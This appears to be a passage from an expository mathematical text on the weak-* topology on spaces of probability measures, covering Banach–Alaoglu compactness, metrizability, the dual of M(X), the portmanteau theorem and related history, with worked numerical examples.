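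The other proof is in Mathlib, the main mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean. It starts with compact sets instead of open ones. Mathlib's *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem* defines the value of a compact set K as the infimum of L(f) over functions f ≥ 0 that are at least 1 on K, and uses the library's existing tools to turn these values into a measure. Mathlib initially had a proof that the measure exists but not that it is unique. Yongxi Lin pointed out the gap on 30 July 2025 and announced a formal proof of uniqueness on 7 August, in the discussion Lin (2025), *Uniqueness in Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem*.

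By 2026, Mathlib's documentation for *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for real-linear functionals* listed the full correspondence on locally compact Hausdorff spaces: the integral of f equals L(f), the measure is regular, two regular measures with the same integrals are equal, and every regular measure comes from a positive functional. A companion file, *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for ℝ≥0*, has the same results for functions and functionals with non-negative values. Mathlib also shows that every non-regular finite measure on a compact Hausdorff space has a regular counterpart that gives every continuous function the same integral. In the example with ordinals, that counterpart is the point mass at Ω.

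Both proofs are about positive functionals. A further goal for Lean is to identify the dual with measures, with norm equal to total variation. *The Spectral Theorem*, a project page, lists the complex version, for continuous functions that vanish at infinity, as an intended addition to Mathlib. One obstacle was that Mathlib defined total variation for signed measures but not for complex ones, as Butterley (2025) noted that April in *Total variation for complex measures (and vector measures)*. By June, a definition for complex measures was awaiting review.

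## 1912 to 1940: the weak-* topology and the compactness of the set of beliefs

Throughout, X is a compact metric space. Total variation is often too strict a measure of closeness for beliefs, because it compares them on all continuous functions of norm at most 1 at once. The weak-* topology on M(X) compares measures on only finitely many functions at a time, so more sequences converge and P(X) becomes compact. Eduard Helly proved the first compactness theorem of this kind in 1912, for intervals, and Leonidas Alaoglu published the general version in 1940.

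### Neighbourhoods of a belief

Take a measure μ in M(X), finitely many functions f_1, …, f_n in C(X) and a number ε > 0. The corresponding basic neighbourhood of μ is

V(μ; f_1, …, f_n; ε) is the set of all ν in M(X) with |ν(f_i) − μ(f_i)| < ε for i = 1, …, n.

A subset of M(X) is weak-* open if it contains a basic neighbourhood of each of its points. The weak-* topology is the coarsest topology (the one with the fewest open sets) in which the map μ ↦ μ(f) is continuous for every f in C(X). A sequence μ_n converges to μ in this topology exactly when μ_n(f) → μ(f) for every f in C(X), possibly at different speeds for different f. The star in the name comes from the usual notation C(X)* for the dual of C(X), which is M(X).

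If the f_i are bets, a basic neighbourhood of a belief contains the beliefs under which these bets have almost the same prices. Two beliefs in the same neighbourhood can still be very different. Let μ be the uniform measure on [0,1], and let ν give probability ½ to each of the points ½ ± 1/√12. Under both measures, x, x² and x³ have expectations 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so ν lies in V(μ; x, x², x³; ε) for every ε. The expectation of x⁴ is 0.2 under μ and about 0.194 under ν, so adding x⁴ to the list with ε = 0.005 excludes ν.

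Any two different measures have disjoint neighbourhoods, because some f in C(X) has different expectations under them. This f, with ε equal to half the difference, defines the two neighbourhoods. Limits are therefore unique.

If X is infinite, every basic neighbourhood V(μ; f_1, …, f_n; ε) in M(X) contains a line. Given n + 1 different points x_j, the n linear equations c_1f_i(x_1) + … + c_{n+1}f_i(x_{n+1}) = 0 have n + 1 unknowns, so they have a solution with the c_j not all 0. The signed measure ρ = c_1δ_{x_1} + … + c_{n+1}δ_{x_{n+1}} is then nonzero and satisfies ρ(f_i) = 0 for every i, so μ + tρ lies in the neighbourhood for every real t. Weak-* neighbourhoods in M(X) are therefore unbounded in total variation.

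### Comparison with total variation

The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge to δ_1 in the weak-* topology, because f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … converges to f(1) for every continuous f on [0,1]. But each of them assigns probability 0 to the event "the outcome is exactly 1", which has probability 1 under δ_1, so each is at total variation distance 1 from δ_1. Convergence of the expectations of continuous functions therefore does not guarantee convergence of the probability of every event.

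Measures with densities can behave in the same way. Let μ_n have density 1 + sin(2πnx) on [0,1]. For large n, a continuous f is nearly constant over each period of the sine, so the contributions from the sine's positive and negative halves nearly cancel, and μ_n(f) tends to the expectation of f under the uniform measure. For f(x) = x, μ_n(f) is ½ − 1/(2πn), which is about 0.341 for n = 1 and 0.484 for n = 10. The total variation distance between μ_n and the uniform measure is half the integral of |sin(2πnx)|, which is 1/π, or about 0.318, for every n.

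Convergence in total variation always implies weak-* convergence, because |μ_n(f) − μ(f)| is at most 2‖f‖ times the total variation distance between μ_n and μ. On a finite space the two kinds of convergence agree, because every indicator function is continuous there.

### Compactness of P(X)

P(X) is compact in the weak-* topology. The proof uses Andrey Tychonoff's theorem that a product of any number of compact spaces is compact. A point of the product is a list with one entry from each space, and the product has the coarsest topology that makes each entry a continuous function of the list.

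For each f in C(X), let I_f be the interval [−‖f‖, ‖f‖]. A point L of the product of these intervals assigns to each f a number L(f) with |L(f)| ≤ ‖f‖. So L is a functional on C(X), but it need not be linear. The product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

We can map each belief μ to its list of expectations L, with entries L(f) = μ(f). Different beliefs have different lists, by the uniqueness part of the Riesz–Markov theorem. Basic neighbourhoods in the weak-* topology and in the product topology both restrict finitely many entries of the list. The map therefore identifies P(X) under the weak-* topology with a subspace of the product.

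It remains to check that this subset is closed, since a closed subset of a compact space is compact. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, a list comes from a belief exactly when it satisfies three kinds of condition:

- L(af + bg) − aL(f) − bL(g) = 0 for all f and g in C(X) and all numbers a and b;
- L(f) ≥ 0 for every f ≥ 0;
- L(1) = 1.

Each condition involves at most three entries of the list, and each entry is a continuous function of the list, so the lists that satisfy the condition form a closed set. Any intersection of closed sets is closed, so the lists that satisfy every condition also form a closed set. This proves the theorem.

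The argument by itself shows only that the positive, normalised linear functionals form a compact set. The Riesz–Markov theorem represents each of these functionals by a countably additive probability measure, so a limit of beliefs is again a belief. This step uses the compactness of X and can fail on non-compact spaces.

The same argument, with I_f replaced by [−r‖f‖, r‖f‖] and only the linearity conditions kept, shows that the signed measures of total variation at most r form a weak-* compact set, for every r. This is the Banach–Alaoglu theorem for C(X), and Hanche-Olsen (2004), in *Topological vector spaces*, proves it in this way for the dual of any normed space. The corresponding statement for the norm is false whenever X is infinite, because closed unit balls are compact in the norm only in finite dimensions, as the textbook section *Alaoglu’s Theorem* points out. P(X) is not compact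 in total variation either. The point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3, … in [0,1] are all at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence converges. A coarser topology has fewer open sets, so a set is more likely to be compact in it, and *Advanced Analysis, Notes 11*, a set of lecture notes on Banach spaces, gives this as one reason to prefer a coarser topology.

If K is a non-empty weak-* closed set of beliefs and f is continuous, then K contains a worst case, a belief that gives f the smallest expectation, because K is compact and the expectation of f is a weak-* continuous function of the belief. Closedness in total variation would not be enough. For example, the set K_0 of beliefs on [0,1] that give the point 1 probability 0 is closed in total variation. It contains the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, under which the function 1 − x has expectations 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, …, so the infimum over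 K_0 is 0. But only δ_1 gives 1 − x expectation 0, and δ_1 is not in K_0, so no belief in K_0 attains the infimum.

### Helly, Banach and Alaoglu

In 1912 Helly proved the compactness theorem now known as his selection principle. If functions α_n on [a,b] have total variations below a common bound and their values at one point are bounded, then some subsequence converges at every point to a function of bounded variation. By Riesz's theorem of 1909, every bounded linear functional on C([a,b]) has the form f ↦ ∫f dα for some α of bounded variation. Approximating f uniformly by step functions shows that the integrals ∫f dα_n converge along the subsequence too, so every bounded sequence of functionals on C([a,b]) has a weak-* convergent subsequence.

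For the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, the function α_n jumps from 0 to 1 at the nth point. At each x < 1, α_n(x) is eventually 0, and α_n(1) = 1 for every n. The limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so it corresponds to δ_1.

The paper, *Über lineare Funktionaloperationen*, takes up 33 pages of the Vienna academy's proceedings, according to the bibliography *Mathematical Papers of E. Helly, Published in Journals*. Riesz's work on functionals with prescribed values had inspired it, and MacTutor's *Eduard Helly* credits it with two more results that later became standard tools: the Hahn–Banach theorem for C([a,b]), which Helly gave while simplifying a proof Riesz had published the year before, and the uniform boundedness principle for linear functionals on the same space.

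Stefan Banach's 1932 book *Théorie des opérations linéaires* replaced C([a,b]) with an arbitrary separable normed space, one with a countable dense subset. The English review *Banach on Linear Operations* (1934) describes the book as the climax of a long series of researches that Volterra, Fredholm, Hilbert and others began. Banach still worked with sequences, proving that every bounded sequence of functionals on such a space has a weak-* convergent subsequence. *Weak Sequential Compactness* (2019), slides for a real analysis course, states this version under Helly's name and proves it by a diagonal argument.

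Let g_1, g_2, … be dense in C(X), and let μ_1, μ_2, … be beliefs. The expectations μ_n(g_1) lie in a bounded interval, so they converge along some subsequence of the beliefs. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the expectations of g_2 also converge, and so on. Take the k-th belief from the k-th subsequence and call it ν_k. For each j, the beliefs ν_j, ν_{j+1}, … form a subsequence of the j-th subsequence, so the expectations ν_k(g_j) converge as k → ∞.

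Any other f in C(X) has some g_j within ε of it, and then

|ν_k(f) − ν_l(f)| ≤ 2ε + |ν_k(g_j) − ν_l(g_j)|.

Hence the numbers ν_k(f) converge too. Their limit L(f) is linear and positive in f, and L(1) = 1, so by the Riesz–Markov theorem L(f) is the expectation of f under a belief μ. Therefore ν_k → μ in the weak-* topology.

The dense sequence exists for every compact metric space. On [0,1] it can consist of the polynomials with rational coefficients. On the history space it can consist of the functions that depend on finitely many symbols and have rational values, because the first T symbols determine any continuous function up to a given error once T is large enough. Beliefs about histories therefore converge in the weak-* topology exactly when, for each finite string, the probability that the history begins with that string converges. For example, the beliefs "a single 1, at time n" converge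 to the belief "all zeros" as n grows, because both give every string of length T the same probability once n > T.

Alaoglu proved, without assuming a countable dense set, that the closed unit ball in the dual of every normed space is weak-* compact. The result appeared in his 1938 thesis and then in *Weak topologies of normed linear spaces* (Alaoglu, 1940), in the *Annals of Mathematics*. A diagonal argument cannot handle uncountably many functions, so the general proof needs Tychonoff's theorem, which in its full generality is equivalent to the axiom of choice. For beliefs on a compact metric space, the diagonal argument is enough.

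### A metric on P(X)

Let f_1, f_2, … be dense in the unit ball of C(X), the set of continuous functions with norm at most 1. For beliefs μ and ν, define

d(μ, ν) = Σ 2^(−k)|μ(f_k) − ν(f_k)|, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

Each difference is at most 2, so the sum is finite. The sum is a metric on P(X), because beliefs that agree on a dense set of functions agree on all of C(X). This metric gives P(X) the weak-* topology.

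Every d-ball around a belief μ contains a weak-* neighbourhood of μ. Given ε > 0, choose n so large that the terms of d(μ, ν) with k > n add up to less than ε/2 for all beliefs μ and ν. If |ν(f_k) − μ(f_k)| < ε/2 for k = 1, …, n, then the first n terms also add up to less than ε/2, so d(μ, ν) < ε.

Conversely, every weak-* neighbourhood V(μ; g_1, …, g_m; ε) contains a d-ball. Dividing every g_j and ε by the same positive constant does not change the neighbourhood, so we can assume each g_j has norm at most 1. For each j choose an f_k within ε/4 of g_j, and let K be the largest index k used. If d(μ, ν) < 2^(−K)ε/2, then |ν(f_k) − μ(f_k)| < ε/2 for each chosen f_k. Replacing f_k by g_j changes the difference of expectations by at most 2 × ε/4, because μ − ν has total variation at most 2. So |ν(g_j) − μ(g_j)| < ε for every j.

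On [0,1], the powers x, x², x³, … can replace the f_k. They work even though they are not dense in the unit ball, because polynomials are dense in C([0,1]) and the expectation of a polynomial depends only on the expectations of finitely many powers. The distance between δ_a and δ_1 is then (2 − 2a)/(2 − a), which is 0.182 for a = 0.9, 0.0198 for a = 0.99 and 0.0020 for a = 0.999. The uniform measure and the two-point measure with the same first three moments are about 0.0017 apart, although their total variation distance is 1.

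The exact distances depend on the choice of functions and have little meaning in themselves. Other metrics give the same topology on P(X). In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) use any such metric, for example the Prokhorov metric, to define the distance between two credal sets (non-empty, closed, convex sets of beliefs) on a compact metric space X. This distance is the smallest r such that every belief in either set is within r of some belief in the other. Their main theorem is that if a rule maps each credal set on X to a credal set on X and is continuous for this distance, it leaves at least one credal set unchanged.

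Compactness alone does not guarantee such a fixed point. On the space {0,1}, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for the outcome 1. Caprio and colleagues give an example of an updating rule that fixes no interval. With the step size set to 0.1, the rule raises both ends of the interval by 0.1 if the upper end is below 0.9. Otherwise it lowers both by 0.1, cutting off anything below 0. No interval is fixed because the upper end always moves. Even when a fixed point exists, repeated updating may not converge to it, and Caprio and colleagues need stronger assumptions than continuity to ensure that it does.

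### Sequences in M(X)

The second half of the metric proof used a bound on the total variation of μ − ν, so it also works on any bounded subset of M(X), and sequences are enough to describe the topology there too. If X is infinite, sequences are not enough on all of M(X), because every weak-* convergent sequence is bounded in total variation but weak-* neighbourhoods are not.

To prove that convergent sequences are bounded, suppose that ν_n(f) converges for every f in C(X) but the norms ‖ν_n‖ are unbounded. For each k choose an index n_k with ‖ν_{n_k}‖ ≥ 4^k. Start from f_0 = 0, and given f_{k−1} choose h with ‖h‖ ≤ 3^(−k) and ν_{n_k}(h) ≥ (2/3)·3^(−k)‖ν_{n_k}‖. The values of ν_{n_k} at f_{k−1} + h and f_{k−1} − h differ by 2ν_{n_k}(h), so at least one of them has absolute value at least ν_{n_k}(h). Let f_k be one of these two functions for which this bound holds.

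The f_k converge uniformly to a continuous function f, and ‖f − f_k‖ ≤ ½·3^(−k). Therefore

|ν_{n_k}(f)| ≥ (2/3 − 1/2)·3^(−k)‖ν_{n_k}‖ ≥ (4/3)^k/6.

The right side grows without bound, which contradicts the convergence of ν_n(f). This is a case of the uniform boundedness principle, which Helly had already proved for intervals. According to MacTutor, he used the "gliding hump" method, which also builds a single bad function out of small pieces.

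Here is a set in M(X) whose closure sequences cannot reach. Let x_1, x_2, … be different points of X. For each n ≥ 2, put into a set A all the measures

n(δ_{x_i} − δ_{x_j}) with 1 ≤ i < j ≤ n^n.

Every basic neighbourhood V(0; f_1, …, f_m; ε) of 0 contains a member of A. To find one, we cut the range of each f_k into pieces shorter than ε/n. The number of pieces grows in proportion to n, so there are at most (Cn)^m combinations of pieces for some constant C, which is less than n^n for large n. Two of the n^n points must then have values in the same piece for every f_k, and n times the difference of their point masses gives each f_k a value between −ε and ε. With two functions whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, n = 5 is enough, because 51 pieces for each function make 2,601 combinations and there are 3,125 points.

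So 0 lies in the weak-* closure of A, but no sequence in A converges to 0. A convergent sequence is bounded in total variation. The measures for a given n all have total variation 2n, so only finitely many members of A lie within any bound. The sequence therefore takes finitely many values, and its limit is one of them. In a metric space, every point in the closure of a set is the limit of a sequence in that set, so no metric gives the weak-* topology on all of M(X). The usual remedy is to use nets instead of sequences, whose index sets can be much larger than 1, 2, 3, …. A set is closed exactly when it contains the limit of every convergent net of its members.

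Convex sets do not need this remedy. By a theorem that Mark Krein and Vitold Šmulian published in 1940, a convex set E in the dual of a Banach space is weak-* closed if, for every r > 0, its members of norm at most r form a weak-* compact set. MathWorld's *Banach-Alaoglu Theorem* presents this as a kind of converse to Alaoglu's theorem. Now let E be a convex subset of M(X) that contains the limit of every weak-* convergent sequence of its members. Its part of norm at most r lies in a compact set on which a metric gives the topology, and no sequence leads out of this part, so the part is compact. By the Krein–Šmulian theorem, E is closed. One can thus check closedness with sequences even for unbounded convex sets, such as the sets of measure-and-number pairs in infra-Bayesianism. (The theorem does not imply that a single sequence from a convex set reaches each point of its closure; one may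 have to take limits of limits.)

### The weak-* dual of M(X) is C(X)

For each f in C(X), the map ν ↦ ν(f) is a weak-* continuous linear functional on M(X), by the definition of the topology. There are no others:

> If Λ is a weak-* continuous linear functional on M(X), then there is exactly one f in C(X) with Λ(ν) = ν(f) for every ν in M(X).

Since Λ is continuous at 0, there are functions f_1, …, f_n and a number η > 0 such that |Λ(ν)| < 1 whenever |ν(f_i)| < η for every i. If ν(f_i) = 0 for every i, then (tν)(f_i) = 0 for every i and every t > 0, so |Λ(tν)| < 1 and |Λ(ν)| < 1/t. Since t is arbitrary, Λ(ν) = 0.

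Hence Λ(ν) depends only on the n numbers ν(f_1), …, ν(f_n): if two measures share them, Λ is 0 on the difference. These vectors form a subspace of n-dimensional space, and Λ gives a linear function on it. Linear algebra extends this function to the whole n-dimensional space, where it has the form c_1y_1 + … + c_ny_n. Therefore

Λ(ν) = c_1ν(f_1) + … + c_nν(f_n) = ν(c_1f_1 + … + c_nf_n),

and f = c_1f_1 + … + c_nf_n is continuous. For uniqueness, apply Λ to point masses, which gives f(x) = Λ(δ_x).

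The lecture notes *Weak Topologies* use a separation argument instead of the extension step. The vectors (Λ(ν), ν(f_1), …, ν(f_n)) form a subspace of (n + 1)-dimensional space that does not contain (1, 0, …, 0). Some linear equation therefore holds on the subspace but not at that point, and solving it for Λ(ν) gives the coefficients.

We can use the formula f(x) = Λ(δ_x) to test whether Λ is weak-* continuous, since f must then be continuous. Let Λ(ν) = ν({1}) on M([0,1]). Then f is 1 at 1 and 0 elsewhere, which is not continuous, so Λ is not weak-* continuous. We can also see this from the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, because Λ is 0 on all of them and 1 on their limit.

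A similar result holds on P(X) alone. Let G be a weak-* continuous function on P(X) that respects mixtures, so that G(tμ + (1 − t)ν) = tG(μ) + (1 − t)G(ν) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. The function g(x) = G(δ_x) is continuous because δ_{x_n} → δ_x whenever x_n → x. Since G respects mixtures, G(μ) = μ(g) for every finite mixture μ of point masses. Any other belief μ can be approximated by such mixtures, by cutting X into finitely many small pieces and moving the probability of each piece to one of its points. As the pieces shrink, the expectation of each continuous function converges to its expectation under μ, so G(μ) = μ(g) for every belief μ by the continuity of G.

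Together with the Hahn–Banach theorem, the description of the dual allows a continuous function to separate a belief from a set of beliefs. If K is a non-empty, weak-* closed, convex set of beliefs and μ is a belief outside it, then there is an f in C(X) with

μ(f) < the smallest value of ν(f) over ν in K.

Hanche-Olsen proves the general form, which has a continuous linear functional in place of f. This functional corresponds to a continuous function by the theorem above. For example, let K be the set of all mixtures of δ_0 and δ_1 on [0,1], and let μ be the uniform measure. The function f(x) = −x(1 − x) has expectation 0 under every belief in K and −1/6 under μ. If f is the payoff of a bet, everyone with a belief in K values the bet at 0, and someone with belief μ would pay to avoid it.

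### The dual for the norm topology

When X is infinite, the norm topology on M(X) has more open sets than the weak-* topology, and it has more continuous linear functionals. For any bounded Borel function g, continuous or not, |ν(g)| is at most the supremum of |g| times the total variation of ν, so the map ν ↦ ν(g) is norm-continuous. In particular, the probability of every event is a norm-continuous function of the belief.

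Some norm-continuous functionals are not expectations of any function. Let Λ(ν) be the total mass that ν puts on single points. If this were ν(g) for some g, then g(x) = Λ(δ_x) = 1 for every x, and Λ(ν) would be ν(X). But for the uniform measure on [0,1], Λ(ν) is 0 and ν(X) is 1. More generally, any bounded function g on [0,1], Borel or not, gives a norm-continuous functional that adds up g(x)ν({x}) over the points where ν has mass. C([0,1]) has as many members as there are real numbers, and there are more bounded functions g than that.

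The set K_0 of beliefs that give the point 1 probability 0 shows how the choice of topology affects separation. K_0 is convex and closed in total variation, and the functional ν ↦ ν({1}) separates it from δ_1. No continuous function separates them, because K_0 contains the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, and for any f in C([0,1]) their expectations f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … converge to f(1), the expectation under δ_1. The separation theorem does not apply in the weak-* topology because K_0 is not closed there; its closure contains δ_1.

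When probabilists say that measures converge weakly, they mean weak-* convergence. In functional analysis, however, the "weak topology" on M(X) is the coarsest topology in which all norm-continuous linear functionals are continuous. The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … do not converge to δ_1 in this topology, because ν ↦ ν({1}) is one of these functionals.

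## 1940 to 1968: what convergence of expectations preserves

Suppose beliefs μ_n on a compact metric space X converge to μ in the weak-* topology. The probability of an event can still jump in the limit. For example, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge to the point mass at 1, so the event {1} has probability 0 throughout the sequence but probability 1 in the limit. By the portmanteau theorem, such a jump can occur only if μ assigns positive probability to the event's boundary, which in this example is the point 1.

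### The portmanteau theorem

The interior A° of a set A is the largest open set inside A, and its closure Ā is the smallest closed set that contains A. The boundary ∂A is the part of the closure outside the interior. These are the points with both points of A and points outside A arbitrarily close to them. For example, the boundary of [0.2, 0.5) is {0.2, 0.5}. A Borel set A is a continuity set of μ if μ(∂A) = 0.

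The limit superior (lim sup) of a bounded sequence of numbers is the largest limit of any of its subsequences, and the limit inferior (lim inf) is the smallest.

> Let μ and μ_1, μ_2, … be probability measures on a compact metric space X. The following conditions are equivalent:
>
> - μ_n(f) → μ(f) for every f in C(X).
> - lim sup μ_n(F) ≤ μ(F) for every closed set F.
> - lim inf μ_n(G) ≥ μ(G) for every open set G.
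> - μ_n(A) → μ(A) for every Borel set A with μ(∂A) = 0.

Barczy and Pap (2006), in *Portmanteau theorem for unbounded measures*, attribute the portmanteau theorem to the Russian mathematician A. D. Alexandrov, who wrote a three-part paper on set functions in the 1940s. The three parts take up 178 pages, going by the page numbers in the references of Varadarajan (1961), *Convergence of stochastic processes*. The journal received the last part, Alexandroff (1943), *Additive set-functions in abstract spaces*, in December 1940.

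Many probabilists know the theorem from Patrick Billingsley's 1968 textbook. Its second edition, Billingsley (1999), *Convergence of Probability Measures*, proves it for every metric space, with bounded continuous functions in place of C(X). As a joke, the bibliography lists a 1915 paper by Jean-Pierre Portmanteau of the University of Felletin, whose title translates as "Hope for the empty set?". Felletin is a small French town without a university.

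### Proof

Assume that expectations converge, and let F be a non-empty closed set. For ε > 0 let f_ε(x) = max(1 − d(x, F)/ε, 0), where d(x, F) is the distance from x to F. This continuous function is 1 on F and 0 outside F^ε, the set of points at distance less than ε from F. Therefore μ_n(F) ≤ μ_n(f_ε) for every n, and

lim sup μ_n(F) ≤ μ(f_ε) ≤ μ(F^ε).

As ε tends to 0, the sets F^ε shrink to F because F is closed, so μ(F^ε) → μ(F) by countable additivity. This proves the bound for closed sets. The bound for open sets is equivalent, because μ_n(G) = 1 − μ_n(X∖G).

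Now apply the open-set bound to the interior of a Borel set A and the closed-set bound to its closure:

μ(A°) ≤ lim inf μ_n(A°) ≤ lim inf μ_n(A) ≤ lim sup μ_n(A) ≤ lim sup μ_n(Ā) ≤ μ(Ā).

The two ends differ by μ(∂A). If this is 0, all the terms are equal and μ_n(A) → μ(A).

To derive convergence of expectations from convergence on continuity sets, Billingsley (1971), in *Weak Convergence of Measures*, cuts the range of f into thin layers. At most m of the disjoint events "f = t" can have probability 1/m or more under μ, so only countably many levels t have positive probability. He can therefore choose levels a_0 < a_1 < … < a_k that each have probability zero, with consecutive levels less than ε apart, a_0 below all values of f and a_k above them. Let A_i be the set where a_{i−1} ≤ f < a_i. Since f is continuous, it must equal a_{i−1} or a_i at any boundary point of A_i. Hence μ(∂A_i) =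 0, and so μ_n(A_i) → μ(A_i).

Let r be f rounded down to the nearest level. Its expectation under μ_n is a_0μ_n(A_1) + … + a_{k−1}μ_n(A_k), which converges to μ(r). Rounding changes the expectation of f by at most ε under any belief, so |μ_n(f) − μ(f)| < 3ε for all large n. Since ε was arbitrary, μ_n(f) → μ(f).

The last step used the continuity of f only to locate the boundary points of A_i. If f is a bounded Borel function whose set of discontinuities D has μ(D) = 0, then every boundary point of A_i either lies in D or is a point where f equals one of the two levels, so μ_n(f) → μ(f) still holds. For example, if μ is the uniform measure, f can be the payoff of a bet that pays x when x ≥ ½ and nothing otherwise, since this payoff jumps only at ½.

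Mathlib's *Characterizations of weak convergence of finite measures and probability measures* contains machine-checked proofs of the closed-set bound and of its equivalence with the open-set bound. Butler (2019), in *Weak Convergence of Topological Measures*, calls the result Aleksandrov's theorem and extends it to set functions whose corresponding functionals need not be linear.

### Events with a boundary of positive probability

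When μ(∂A) > 0, the chain of inequalities still implies that any limit of μ_n(A) lies between μ(A°) and μ(Ā). These bounds cannot be improved. We can cut ∂A into finitely many Borel pieces of diameter less than 1/n. Each piece has a point of A within 1/n of it. We move the piece's probability to that point and leave the probability outside ∂A where it is. No probability moves further than 2/n, so the new beliefs μ_n converge to μ. All the probability that was on the boundary is now in A, so μ_n(A) = μ(A°) + μ(∂A) = μ(Ā) for every n. If we instead move each piece's probability to a nearby point outside A, then μ_n(A) = μ(A°) for every n.

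The probability of A is a weak-* continuous function of the belief at μ exactly when μ(∂A) = 0. For example, let μ be an equal mixture of the uniform measure on [0,1] and the point mass at ½, and let A = [0, ½). The interior of A has probability ¼ and the closure ¾. Moving the point mass to ½ − 1/n or ½ + 1/n, with n ≥ 2, gives beliefs that converge to μ as n grows, but the probability of A is ¾ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

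### Grid points and the uniform distribution

Let μ_n give probability 1/n to each of the points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The expectation μ_n(f) is a Riemann sum for the integral of f, so μ_n converges to the uniform measure μ. For f(x) = x, the expectation is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 0.55 for n = 10 and 0.505 for n = 100. For f(x) = x², the expectations at the same two values of n are 0.385 and about 0.338, and the limit is 1/3. For the discontinuous bet that pays x when x ≥ ½, they are 0.45 and 0.3825, and the limit is 0.375.

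For any interval, the number of grid points inside it differs from n times its length by at most 1, so its probability under μ_n is within 1/n of its length. But every grid point is rational, so the set Q of rational numbers in [0,1] has probability 1 under every μ_n, while its probability under μ is 0. This is consistent with the theorem. Every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers, so the interior of Q is empty and its boundary is all of [0,1], and the theorem requires only that the limit of μ_n(Q) lie between 0 and 1.

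Convergence can fail almost as badly on an open set. If we list the rationals in [0,1] and cover the k-th one by an open interval of length at most 1/2^(k+2), the union G of these intervals has total length at most ¼. G contains every grid point, so μ_n(G) = 1 for every n, while μ(G) ≤ ¼. The open-set bound allows this because it only requires lim inf μ_n(G) ≥ μ(G).

Computers rely on this kind of convergence when they simulate a uniform random number by placing a decimal point before n random digits. Billingsley uses the grid with spacing 10^(−n) to explain why this works. With ten digits, the simulated number falls below 0.3 with the correct probability to about ten decimal places, although it is always rational.

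The same thing happens in the De Moivre–Laplace theorem, one of the oldest limit theorems of probability. The number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, once centred and scaled, is approximately normal for large n. For 100 tosses, the scaled number is one of −10, −9.8, −9.6, …, 10. The possible values for all n together form a countable set, which has probability 1 under every coin distribution and probability 0 under the normal distribution.

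### Oscillating densities

The measures ν_n with density 1 + sin(2πnx) on [0,1] also converge to the uniform measure, although their total variation distance from it is 1/π for every n. Unlike the grid measures, they give the rationals probability 0, and the probability they give each event converges to its probability under the uniform measure.

For an interval [a, b],

ν_n([a, b]) − (b − a) = (cos 2πna − cos 2πnb)/(2πn),

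which is at most 1/(πn) in absolute value. For [0, ½] the probability is about 0.818 when n = 1, 0.529 when n = 11 and 0.503 when n = 101. Now let A be any Borel set. For every ε > 0, some union of finitely many disjoint intervals, say N of them, differs from A only on a set of length at most ε. Since |sin| ≤ 1, the integral of sin(2πnx) over A is at most N/(πn) + ε in absolute value. The first term tends to 0 as n grows and ε is arbitrary, so ν_n(A) tends to the length of A.

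The total variation distance does not shrink because the event that best separates ν_n from the uniform measure changes with n. This event, E_n, is the set where sin(2πnx) > 0, which consists of n intervals of length 1/(2n). For every n, the uniform measure gives E_n probability ½, while ν_n gives it ½ + 1/π, or about 0.818. If someone must name an event before learning n, the difference between its two probabilities approaches zero as n grows, but someone who chooses after learning n can always pick E_n and find a difference of about 0.318.

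### Matching the outcomes

On [0,1] there is another way to see what weak-* convergence preserves. Let α be the cumulative distribution function of a belief μ, and let x(s) be the smallest x with α(x) ≥ s. If s is uniform on [0,1], then x(s) has distribution μ. This is the change of variable with which Lebesgue absorbed the Stieltjes integral. Define α_n and x_n(s) in the same way for μ_n. Then

> μ_n → μ in the weak-* topology exactly when x_n(s) → x(s) for all but countably many s.

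If x_n(s) → x(s) for all but countably many s, then f(x_n(s)) → f(x(s)) for the same s, and integrating over s gives μ_n(f) → μ(f). Conversely, suppose μ_n → μ, and let s be a point where x(s) is continuous. If α is continuous at y, then [0, y] is a continuity set of μ and α_n(y) → α(y). If such a y is below x(s), then α(y) < s, so α_n(y) < s and x_n(s) > y for large n. If s′ > s and such a y is above x(s′), then α(y) ≥ s′ > s, so x_n(s) ≤ y for large n. Since y can be arbitrarily close to x(s) in the first case and to x(s′) in the second, every limit point of x_n(s) lies between x(s) and x(s′). Letting s′ decrease to s gives x_n(s) → x(s). Since x(s) is non-decreasing, it has at most countably many discontinuities.

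For the grid, x_n(s) is ns rounded up to a whole number and divided by n, so it is within 1/n of s. For the oscillating densities, α_n(x) lies between x and x + 1/(πn), so x_n(s) is within 1/(πn) of s, or about 0.032 for n = 10. In both cases one can draw a uniform outcome and an outcome from the n-th belief together so that they almost coincide, even though the grid belief has total variation distance 1 from the uniform measure. Billingsley proves Anatoliy Skorokhod's generalisation, which gives such matched outcomes in every complete separable metric space.

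### Histories and their prefixes

A prefix of a history is a finite string of symbols with which it begins. Beliefs about histories converge exactly when the probability of every prefix converges, because the functions that depend on finitely many symbols are dense in C(X), where X is the space of histories. Their density also follows from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which a set of continuous functions on a compact space is dense among all continuous functions on that space if it contains the constants, contains all sums and products of its members, and, for any two different points, has a member that takes different values at them. Here the function "the symbol at time t" distinguishes two histories that differ at time t.

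The approximation also has an explicit error bound. If two beliefs assign the same probability to every prefix of length T, their expectations of f differ by no more than f can differ between two histories that share their first T symbols. For the discounted sum h_1/2 + h_2/4 + …, the difference is at most 1/1024 when T = 10, however much the beliefs differ about later symbols. Utility functions that depend on the infinite future in other ways need not have such a bound.

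Billingsley shows that finite-dimensional events also determine convergence for infinite sequences of real numbers, but not for random continuous functions of time. Let z_n be the function on [0,1] that rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1/n], falls back to 0 at 2/n and stays there. At any finite list of times, z_n is 0 once n is large enough. But its maximum is always 1, and the maximum is continuous in the sup norm, so the point masses at z_n do not converge to the point mass at the zero function. The analogous quantity for histories, the largest symbol that ever occurs, is not continuous, because the distance between histories gives little weight to late differences.

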